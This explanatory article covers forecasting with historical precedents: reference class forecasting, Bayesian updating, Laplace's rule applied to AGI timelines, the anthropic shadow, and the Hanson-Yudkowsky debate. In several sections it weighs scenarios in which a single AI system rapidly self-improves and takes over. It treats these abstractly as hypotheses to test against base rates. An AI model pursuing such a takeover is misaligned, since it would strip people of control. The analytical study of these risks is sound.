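# Historical case studies as a test of whether a possible future is likely

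## What it means to test a possible future against the past

In forecasting, a historical case study is an account of a past event used to judge a possible future one. Builders, doctors and publishers reason this way when they ask how long similar jobs took, how similar patients fared or how similar books sold. Futurists, who study the long-run course of technology and society, have applied the same reasoning to much stranger possibilities: that the world economy will start doubling every few months, that one invention will leap decades ahead of everything before it, or that a single company will outgrow the rest of the world and come to dominate it. None of these would break a known law of nature, and past cases are among the few kinds of evidence about whether any of them is likely.

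Arguments about possible futures often confuse three claims. A future is possible if it contains no contradiction and breaks no physical law. Someone has described a mechanism for it if they have set out a chain of causes that would lead to it. It is likely if, on all the evidence, it will probably happen. Describing a mechanism is good evidence that a future is possible but much weaker evidence that it is likely, because a plan that would work if every step went right can still fail most of the time.

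The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, used a construction project to show why plans that look sound run late. A contractor may promise a completion date in good faith, but the schedule holds only if no delivery comes late, nobody goes on strike and the weather stays normal. Each disturbance is improbable, yet the chance of at least one may be large. Suppose there are ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the building finishes on time is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty such hazards, it falls to about 36%. In practice the contractor cannot list every hazard, so a client who wants a realistic date does better to ask how late comparable buildings were.

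The same gap opens up in theories of explosive growth. In 2010 Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discussed a simple model in which knowledge, X, grows at the rate

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, though in reality something outside the model would intervene first. Anyone who assumes mildly increasing returns therefore has a mechanism for an explosion in a single line, and Sandberg found it unsurprising that so many models produce one. The equation cannot reveal what φ is in the actual economy. That takes evidence.

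### Precedents, analogies and trend lines

A precedent is a past event or process that someone claims resembles the one they are forecasting in the respect that matters. A case study follows one precedent closely enough to see what produced its outcome, but a single case can't show how often that outcome occurs. Estimating that frequency requires a reference class, which is the set of past cases to which the new case supposedly belongs. The base rate is how often a given outcome occurred within that set.

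Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel. A publisher who considers the author, style and plot takes the inside view, which means reasoning from the particulars of the case. One who asks how novels of that type have sold takes the outside view, which means forecasting from the results of similar past cases without modeling the new one in detail. Most forecasters have some information of both kinds, but Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on the particulars even when these are scanty and unreliable.

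Loose analogies can easily pass for precedents. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described an analogy as something like a reference class "but with lower standards", since the cases may be few and the resemblance weak. Comparing advanced AI with the arrival of a new intelligent species is an analogy of this sort. It may be apt, but nobody has a list of such arrivals from which to count outcomes. Kokotajlo's larger complaint was that people had stretched "outside view" to cover deference to experts, gut feeling and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from work with reference classes, so someone who merely finds an idea weird cannot cite that evidence as support.

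Extending a trend line also differs from using a precedent. The forecaster takes a single series and assumes that whatever drove it will keep driving it, whereas a precedent is a separate case whose outcome is already on record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*, named for the date on which their curve for human population went to infinity. Sandberg notes that actual population has not followed curves of this type since about 1970.

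### The textbook committee

The standard illustration of the inside and outside views comes from Kahneman's career. In the 1970s he persuaded Israeli education officials that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to design the curriculum and write its textbook. The team included experienced teachers, some psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula who was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. According to Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to deliver a finished draft to the ministry. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

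Kahneman then asked Fox whether he could think of other teams that had built a curriculum from nothing, and how long they had needed from the same stage. Fox knew the details of several, and estimated that about 40% of such teams had never finished. All the finished ones he could think of had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman, hoping their own team would do better, asked how it compared in skills and resources. Fox said it was below average, but not by much.

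So the fastest comparable team had taken nearly three times as long as the longest estimate anyone on this team had given. Fox knew that record but had never connected it with the forecast, and his estimate had agreed with everyone else's. After a few minutes of aimless debate, the team went back to work as if nothing had happened. The book took eight more years. By then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the textbook.

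Kahneman does not treat the story as proof, and he calls the close match between the forecast and the result "surely a fluke". Fox also produced his figures informally, from memory. The story is more useful for explaining the team's error. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the rest and written when commitment was highest. It could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that later delayed it. But a forecaster can allow for such troubles without foreseeing them, because other teams' completion times already include the delays they cause. Fox's figures provided what Kahneman calls a baseline prediction, the forecast one would make knowing only a case's category. Facts about the particular case then justify adjusting that forecast up or down.

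### From the anecdote to a method

The 1977 report by Kahneman and Tversky contains an early version of the method, in five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of outcomes within it, and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. Next comes a judgment of how well such intuitions predict results, expressed as a correlation, r, between 0 and 1. The last step pulls the intuitive estimate back toward the class:

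corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert that success rate into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If the publisher's impressions had no predictive value, the forecast for every book would be 4,000.

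A forecaster who follows this rule will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything on record. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this objection but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional. Their reasoning is hard to fault for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts. It is less convincing where one missed exception would do more harm than a great many false alarms, as is true of several of the futures that worry people. They also said that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically.

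Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo later applied the lesson to business. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. It retold the committee's story and defined the outside view as attention to "a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". A decade later, the two restated the approach for managers and described an experiment that *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) summarises. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, the group's average expectation was 20% lower but still too high.

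Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the idea into reference class forecasting, a method for estimating the cost of large construction projects. It was needed because rail projects had cost on average 45% more than forecast and roads 20% more, with no improvement over the seventy years for which he had data. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and places the new project within that distribution. For Britain's Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compiled data on 172 completed roads, 80% of which had overrun by 32% or less. For a road estimated at £100 million, a funder would therefore need a budget of £132 million to be 80% sure of staying within it, or £115 million for a 50% chance.

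The first recorded use came in October 2004, on a proposed second line for the Edinburgh tram. The promoters had added a quarter to a base cost of £255 million for contingency and optimism, giving about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the department's rail figures and estimated that a 50% chance of staying within budget required £357 million and an 80% chance required £400 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the eventual overrun at 52% in real terms. That figure covers the tram project as a whole, so it is an imperfect test of the 2004 estimate. It was also well below the 143% overrun at which a project counted as an outlier among 63 light rail projects. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), British officials must still adjust their estimates for optimism in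 light of past forecast errors.

Construction suits the method unusually well because forecasters have plenty of finished projects to draw on and overruns are easy to measure. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky had already described some forecasts as "essentially unique", such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia. As a partial remedy, they proposed changing the quantity being forecast. The costs of two unlike development projects may not be comparable, but their percentage overruns can still belong to one class. A futurist can do the same by asking how often any technology has jumped ten years ahead of its trend, instead of when one particular machine will appear.

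In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson raised the distinction on a futurist mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He asked whether its members overestimated technical change because they imagined how an innovation would come about instead of checking how long similar ones had taken. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI, and the two have disagreed ever since about which cases count.

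### Three kinds of sharp break

Choosing past cases also requires knowing what sort of change the forecast is about. A sharp break is a change far faster or larger than the previous trend would suggest, and futurists have used the word "singularity" for many such changes. Sandberg counted nine meanings of the word, including accelerating technological growth, an "intelligence explosion" in which smarter systems build still smarter ones, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He also distinguished global versions, in which the whole economy changes, from local ones, in which the abilities of one entity or small group increase rapidly.

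A prediction of faster economic growth means that total world output will begin to grow at a much higher rate, whoever owns it. In one of Hanson's models that Sandberg reviews, machines able to replace human workers raise annual growth at least tenfold, so that the economy doubles in months. The relevant precedents are therefore earlier changes in the world economy's growth rate.

A jump in one technology, usually called a discontinuity, is a narrower event. Its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If engines had been gaining 10 horsepower a year and a new design suddenly added 100, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. An advance can surprise people without being a discontinuity. Sandberg sketches a case in which machine intelligence improves along a straight line, but onlookers believe it has suddenly shot up because they barely notice differences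 far below the human level. Finding out how common real jumps are requires performance records for many technologies.

The third break is local takeover, in which one project, firm or group outgrows everyone else and gains the power to dominate them. Either of the other two could happen without it. An economy could double every month with thousands of firms sharing the gains, and rivals could copy a startling invention within a year. Sandberg doubted that long historical series of output, population or invention could support or refute an intelligence explosion, because using them presupposes a large-scale process that is already under way. Judging whether a single laboratory could take over requires cases of firms, states or research teams that gained a lead, and a record of what happened to that lead.

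## How much past cases, or their absence, should change a probability

Suppose a researcher finds ten firms, states or research teams that gained a large lead over their rivals, and none went on to dominate the world. That should make a local takeover seem less likely. How much less depends on what people who believe a takeover is likely would have expected in those ten cases, and on whether the cases were a fair test.

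### From past cases to odds

Some scenarios depend on a mechanism that is supposed to give an outcome a certain chance of following whenever certain conditions hold. If those conditions have held in the past, the record of whether the outcome followed can change the scenario's probability. The scenario becomes more probable if that record is more likely assuming the mechanism is real than assuming it isn't, and less probable if the record is less likely.

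Critics can dispute any of the premises. When people argue about whether the first self-replicating molecule or Douglas Engelbart's 1960s computing team is a precedent for AI, they mostly disagree about whether the conditions held.

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, turns the inference into arithmetic. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. For a theory with a single rival,

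odds after = odds before × P(record if the theory is true) / P(record if the rival is true)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, one theory implies that every suitable case has a 30% chance of ending in takeover, its rival implies 1%, and ten cases pass without a takeover. The probability of that record is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, under the first theory and 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, under the rival. The likelihood ratio is about 0.03, so someone who began at even odds between the two should now give the first theory a probability of about 3%.

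In this example, a takeover changes the odds far more than an uneventful case does. A takeover would multiply them by 30, while each uneventful case multiplies them by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, so it takes about ten uneventful cases to cancel one takeover. After ten uneventful cases, a believer might lower the theory's predicted risk from 30% to 5% per case. Those ten cases would then reduce a 50% probability that the theory is true only to 40%, but the believer would have given up most of the original reason for alarm.

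The calculation so far takes it for granted that the cases are relevant. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that they are, and that if they aren't, both theories expect a takeover 1% of the time. The theory now gives the record a probability of

0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.904 = 0.466

and belief in it falls from 50% to about 34%, not to 3%. Another thousand uneventful cases of the same doubtful kind could not push it below a third, because they leave untouched the possibility that none of them was a real test. If the chance of relevance were 90%, the ten cases would bring the theory down to 11%, and no number of them could take it below 9%. Doubt about relevance therefore caps the force of the evidence. Beyond the first few cases, a researcher usually learns more by checking whether they are relevant than by collecting more of them.

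This cap exists because a single doubt applies to all ten cases. If each case had its own separate 50% chance of being relevant, the theory's probability would fall to 17%, and further cases would keep lowering it. In disputes about AI the doubt is usually shared, since "AI is different" is an objection to every precedent. The cases may also not be independent. Ten firms that faced the same competition law and the same powerful governments may all have stopped growing for the same reason. If all ten were certain to have the same outcome, they would count as one case, and the theory's probability would still be 41%.

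### Crucial cases

Political scientists seldom have many revolutions or wars to compare, so they have thought hard about how much they can learn from one case. Harry Eckstein, in *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (1975), proposed looking for crucial cases, which put a theory to an unusually severe test. A theory's failure is hard to excuse in a "most likely" case, where conditions strongly favor it, and its success is impressive in a "least likely" case, where conditions are very unfavorable.

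Eckstein took both of his examples from early twentieth-century social science. Some anthropologists believed that people in small, close-knit societies obeyed custom automatically. Bronisław Malinowski studied such a society, where the theory should have held if it held anywhere, and found that people complied because of social and psychological inducements. Robert Michels argued that a few leaders end up controlling every large organization. He studied socialist parties committed to internal democracy and found oligarchy even there.

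The likelihood ratio shows why such cases are strong evidence. Suppose a firm has every advantage that a takeover theory requires, so that its chance of dominating the world is 95% if the theory is true but still 1% if the rival theory is true. If the firm fails, the ratio is 0.05/0.99, and a 50% probability that the theory is true falls to about 5%. That drop is nearly as large as the one from ten ordinary cases, and far larger than the one from ten cases of doubtful relevance, which left the probability at 34%. In a least likely case, the chance of a takeover might be 5% under the theory and 0.1% under its rival. A takeover would then multiply the odds in favor of the theory by 50, while its absence would barely change them.

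Alexander George and Andrew Bennett, in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005), added that an analyst must also ask how likely the rival theories were to succeed in the case. A theory gains the most support when it succeeds in a case that was unpromising for it and in which its rivals confidently predicted something else. Anyone who already knows that a firm failed can find reasons why it never had much chance, and so relabel a most likely case as a least likely one. The label is much more useful if the analyst chooses it before looking at the outcome.

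### Experiments with structured analogies

All of this assumes that forecasters can find suitable cases and will use them. They may instead stop at the first case that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and looked no further. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, used the episode to argue that experts should list several analogies before anyone makes a forecast.

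To test the idea, they wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those whose outcome experts might have recognized. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a telecommunications company and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. Experts recruited by email chose among three to six possible outcomes for each. Some picked the one they expected. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its ending to one of the listed outcomes. The researchers then applied a fixed rule that took the outcome of the expert's highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

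Averaged across the eight conflicts, 32% of unaided experts' forecasts were right, compared with 46% of forecasts made with structured analogies and 28% expected from random guessing. Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. In the dispute over the dam, they raised accuracy from 50% to 92%. But in the telecommunications bid, forecasts based on analogies were right only 8% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so analogies can also mislead nearly everyone who uses them.

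Experts who thought of only one analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who thought of two or more. Experts who had several analogies and direct experience of the closest one did best, at 60%, though that figure rests on just 23 forecasts. Years of work in conflict management did not improve accuracy. In 22 forecasts, experts rejected the outcome that their own analogies implied. They were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

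Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. The analogy questionnaire took more work and fewer people completed it, so those who did may have been more diligent or had better examples in mind. Experts who tried the method but could think of no analogy went into the unaided group. They scored 34%, so they did not lower that group's average, but moving them left only people with an analogy in the other group. The study also covered only eight conflicts, which is a small sample.

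A later study found a smaller benefit. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the take-up of two new government schemes in a European Union country, one of which offered students up to €400 toward a laptop. Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another twenty recalled analogies first, and their forecasts were 8.4% more accurate. Ten used the Delphi method, revising anonymous forecasts after seeing a summary of everyone's answers, and improved on unaided judgment by 27%. Five met over dinner, pooled their analogies and debated until they reached a consensus, which improved accuracy by 54.4%.

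One dinner and five forecasting questions can't establish much about groups. The weak result for analogies is easier to interpret, because the experts recalled about one analogy each and made the final forecast themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. Green and Armstrong had found less benefit under each of these conditions. Together, the two studies give moderate support for collecting several cases and committing in advance to a way of using them. But both studies concern strikes, takeovers and subsidies, which all have many past examples.

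### Events that have never happened

With an event that has never occurred, a forecaster may have nothing to count except the years without it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such situations, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Assume that an event has the same unknown chance, p, of happening each year, independently of other years. Assume also that before looking at the record, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of getting through n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, and averaging that over all values of p gives

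∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The probability of getting through n + m years is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more uneventful years after n of them, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event happens at some point in the next m years is what remains:

P(event in the next m years) = m/(n + m + 1)

After 100 years without the event, the chance of seeing it in the next 100 is 100/201, or about 50%. If the count begins 10,000 years ago instead, the chance is 100/10,101, or about 1%. Only the starting date differs, so a forecaster who wants a reassuring answer can get one by choosing an early enough start.

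The count should begin when conditions became roughly what they are now, because the rule assumes a constant chance. Asteroids have been striking the Earth under the same laws of motion for billions of years, so a long record of impacts is informative. Nobody could have fought a nuclear war in 1900, so the absence of one before 1945 is no evidence about that risk. For a technology that people have only recently tried to build, the thousands of years in which nobody had it are nearly worthless as evidence.

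In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 20% chance that AGI will arrive in the following 16 years. The chance would be 7% if the count started in 1800 and 43% if it started in 2000.

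Davidson objected mainly to the rule's starting assumption that all values of p are equally plausible. This implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which no one would believe of an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the unit of time. The chance of success within ten years is 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month.

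### A better starting point for AI

Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with an estimate drawn from other technologies. He called the result a semi-informative prior, a prior being the probability one holds before taking some piece of evidence into account. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the simplest version of his model gives

P(event in the next m years) = m/(n + m + N − 1)

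Setting N to 2 restores Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. With N at 300, the starting date matters much less than it does under Laplace's rule. Moving it from 1800 to 2000 raises the chance from 3% to 5%, whereas estimates under Laplace's rule ranged from 7% to 43%.

The difficulty is then how to choose N, and Davidson used several reference classes to do so. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. He listed eleven examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was inventions that transformed work and society, which are much rarer. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, though he conceded that all the arguments for that range were fairly weak.

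He also tried counting effort instead of years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power available to them were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain far more effort than the same number of earlier years. He combined the different ways of counting, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at a probability of about 8% that AGI would be developed by 2036. Other inputs that he considered plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

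Decades without an event should sharply lower the estimate of someone who expected it at once, but barely change that of someone who always expected it to take centuries. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years without success cut the chance for the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. Starting from 1 in 300, the same 64 years cut it only to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arriving soon. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have been pessimistic before the research began.

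A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2022 explanation of the model from the research group Epoch AI, objected that nobody can identify a "first trial" in AI research or give it a sensible probability. Davidson had already conceded in 2021 that research is not literally a series of independent attempts. He argued that the model does not depend on this, because it can be read as a way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might take. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two.

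The objection weakens the model only slightly, given its modest aim. A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out, by design, how capable AI systems already are. Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point for people who would then add such evidence, and anyone using it in 2026 has more than five further years of results to add.

### When the main evidence is a missing precedent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) relied much more heavily on the absence of precedents in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. By "transformative" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person would cost. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, from inventing the algorithms to avoiding a war over Taiwan. They estimated the chance of each one, given that the earlier ones had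 happened, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made many of their estimates by projecting current rates of progress in computing and manufacturing. If early AI greatly sped up research on chips, robots and AI itself, several of the ten probabilities would rise together, and their product could be many times larger. They thought such a speedup unlikely for several reasons, but wrote that "the main evidence that persuades us is the lack of historical precedent".

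They gave six examples of technologies that helped to produce more of themselves. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fueled steam engines. Electricity lowered the cost of making electrical equipment. Computer chips ran the software that engineers used to design better chips. Printed books spread the knowledge needed to print more books, and automobiles carried automobile parts. Better harvests supported more people, who could work out how to improve harvests. Growth did not explode in any of these cases, and they described the feedback as "subcritical".

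The word comes from nuclear physics, and a simple sum explains it. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements k times as large. The total is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is less than 1. If k is one half, the feedback doubles the original gain as it fades. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. Six technologies with k below 1 are evidence about a seventh only if similar things determine k in all seven.

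The calculation from the start of this section shows how much depends on that. Suppose a theory of fast takeoff assigns a 30% chance of setting off an explosion to any technology that helps to make more of itself, and a rival theory assigns 1%. If the two theories start out equally likely, six failures would reduce the probability of the fast-takeoff theory from 50% to 11%. But few believers in a fast takeoff hold that theory. Their mechanism requires machines that replace the people doing the research, which automobiles do not do. If their theory assigns such technologies only a 2% chance of setting off an explosion, the six failures reduce its probability from 50% to 48%.

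Computer chips are the best of the six precedents because design software took over part of the work of designing them. Transistor counts still followed roughly the same trend afterward. This is fair evidence that automating some of the research on a technology need not cause runaway progress, since the remaining human work can limit the overall pace.

In an earlier report on explosive growth, Open Philanthropy interpreted the case of farming quite differently. World output took thousands of years to go from growing at 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Open Philanthropy attributed this acceleration to a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output grew. If that is right, farming was part of a feedback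 process that sped up growth enormously, but over millennia. Electricity, automobiles and chips came into wide use after the loop had broken, so they may all have failed to set off explosive growth for the same reason, and should count as fewer than three independent cases.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that cheap, superhuman AI could accelerate its own development, and their method gave transformative AI a 41% chance of arriving by 2100. But they doubted that expensive, unreliable AI would speed up AI development enough to matter before 2043. Technologies that automated a small part of their own production are reasonable precedents for AI at that stage. They become much weaker precedents as AI takes over more of the research, and they can't justify a figure as low as 0.4% unless the other nine or ten judgments in the chain hold up without them.

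### Survivors and the anthropic shadow

A record can also mislead because of how its cases were selected. Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who survived a process as typical of everyone who entered it. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, since he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and watched them all reach 100, their survival would have been good evidence that the diet is healthy.

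Business histories that cover only celebrated companies have the same problem, because they leave out the firms that tried the same strategy and went bankrupt. The remedy is to treat the way cases were selected as part of the evidence. Kotzen writes in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that most philosophers agree people should reason from everything they know, which often includes how the information was gathered, but disagree about how to do this in practice.

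The disagreement becomes acute when the survivors are the whole human species, because no observer can find their own extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads scientists to underestimate the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The title is their name for the effect and refers to the possible histories that nobody could be alive to observe.

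Their simplest model can be illustrated with 1,000 worlds like the early Earth, each with a 50% chance of a huge eruption during some long period. Life survives such an eruption 10% of the time, so about 500 worlds have no eruption and 50 have one and survive it. Observers later arise on those 550 worlds, but on only 50 of them, or 9%, would they find an eruption in their records. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times that share, and that ratio grows without limit as the chance of surviving approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence" in history-based probability estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

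They saw a possible sign of the effect in the lack of very large, recent impact craters. If a body 100 kilometers across had struck the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. On their view, the absence of such a crater is therefore little evidence of how often bodies that size strike the Earth.

Thomas replied that this reasoning leaves out half of the evidence. Among the worlds with survivors, eruptions are indeed rarer than their true rate. But the fact that life has survived for so long is itself evidence that dangerous eruptions are uncommon, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose that over n generations there have been k eruptions, none of them fatal. If eruptions have chance p in each generation and life survives any one of them with chance q, the probability of that record is proportional to

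pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last term is the same for every p, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio between any two values of p. The record is most probable when p is k/n, the observed frequency. In the extreme case, every eruption is fatal, so the survivors' record contains none. If one theory gives each generation a 30% risk and another gives it 1%, then after ten uneventful generations Thomas's reasoning lowers the first theory's probability from 50% to 3%, as in the takeover example. On the anthropic shadow argument, survivors would see an uneventful past whichever theory was true, so the record doesn't change the odds.

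The dispute is over whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in *Nature* in 2005 that they may not, because observers will always find themselves on a planet that has survived, however often others are sterilized. Thomas replies that the weight of evidence depends on how probable each theory made it, even when nobody could have observed anything else. He imagines a Martian, in no danger herself, who watches Earth get through many generations unharmed. She would conclude that fatal eruptions are rare there, and an Earthling with the same information has no good reason to conclude otherwise. Thomas also considers and rejects the worry that a fatal eruption's effect on how many people ever live might change what someone should infer from being alive at all.

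Thomas has the stronger argument when the question is how dangerous this particular planet has been, because the planet was more likely to survive if its history was safe. Scientists can also avoid much of the dispute by using records that do not depend on human survival. Ćirković and colleagues noted that telescope surveys of nearby asteroids already matter more than old craters for estimating impact risk.

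The anthropic shadow, which hides past events that would have left no one to record them, hardly affects most of the futures in this debate. If a company had come to dominate the world in 1900, or an economy had begun doubling every month, plenty of people would have been left to write about it. The absence of such events from history therefore counts as evidence that they are unlikely, subject to the usual doubt about whether the conditions for them ever existed.

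## Which past events are similar enough to count

Counting past cases requires first deciding which ones are similar enough to group together. Seymour Fox compared Kahneman's textbook committee with other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. He could have compared it with all school textbooks, all committees of academics, or everything Kahneman had organized, and each comparison might have given a different completion date. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event itself determines which rate to use.

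Choosing a narrower class makes the past cases more like the new one but leaves fewer of them to count, and a class narrowed far enough contains only the new case. For example, an insurer might want to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. In invented figures, the rate might be 12% for all men of 60, 25% for the smokers among them and 4% for the marathon runners. The insurer would like the rate for men who both smoke and run marathons, but may have records of only five, one of whom died. That gives a rate of 20%, and one more death would have made it 40%.

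### Four classes for advanced AI

Advanced AI can be compared with four very different classes of past events. The first is technologies that help to make more of themselves, such as steam engines, electricity and computer chips, none of which set off explosive growth. The second is growth transitions. Hanson inferred from the arrival of humans, farming and industry that the world economy might next start doubling every week to month. The third is the arrival of new kinds of mind, for which the closest precedent is the human species, which came to dominate the other large animals. The fourth is prophecies of a new world. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) reports that a blogger known as taw had dismissed the idea that AI would transform the world because such prophecies had a success rate of zero.

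A naive count gives a base rate for enormous change of zero in six for the self-reinforcing technologies listed by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, three in three for growth transitions, one in one for new minds, and zero in hundreds for prophecies. The figures for growth transitions and prophecies are worthless as they stand. An event counts as a growth transition only if it sped up growth, so the list could never contain a failure. The class of prophecies leaves out farming and industry, which did transform the world, because it counts beliefs, and people seldom call a belief a prophecy once it has turned out to be correct.

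### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve its own abilities so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind, an event they nicknamed "foom". By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that long-term historical trends suggest something about the future, but not strongly.

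Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about local takeover. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He understood Yudkowsky's estimate to be more than 10%.

Two people could agree on every historical fact and still end up as far apart as Hanson and Yudkowsky did, simply because they disagree about which facts are relevant. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99, a difference of a factor of 11. The invented record of ten firms would lower the odds by more than that for someone sure that the firms were a fair test, but would only about halve them for someone who gave the firms a 50% chance of being relevant. Most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's early posts were therefore about method.

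### Hanson's case for tested abstractions

Yudkowsky distrusted "surface analogies", meaning likenesses between outcomes that ignore what produced them. Hanson answered that nobody can compare two things without an abstraction, a description that keeps some details and drops the rest. Whether an abstraction is deep or superficial depends on what it is for. In his example, a person working out how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length, the mass of its head and how much energy goes into the recoil. To see why holding it up in a lightning storm is dangerous, they only need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. A hammer and a mask may match in texture and color, which is useful to someone choosing wall art but not to someone packing a tool kit.

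Hanson thought the past was informative about machine minds despite their novelty. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speedup in the growth of a largely self-contained system whose overall capability depends mainly on what it knows. Economies also fit that description, and thousands of researchers had spent decades checking which ideas about growth hold up in practice. On this view, farming is a precedent for AI, even though the technologies are very different, because it brought a sudden and lasting increase in how fast overall capability grew.

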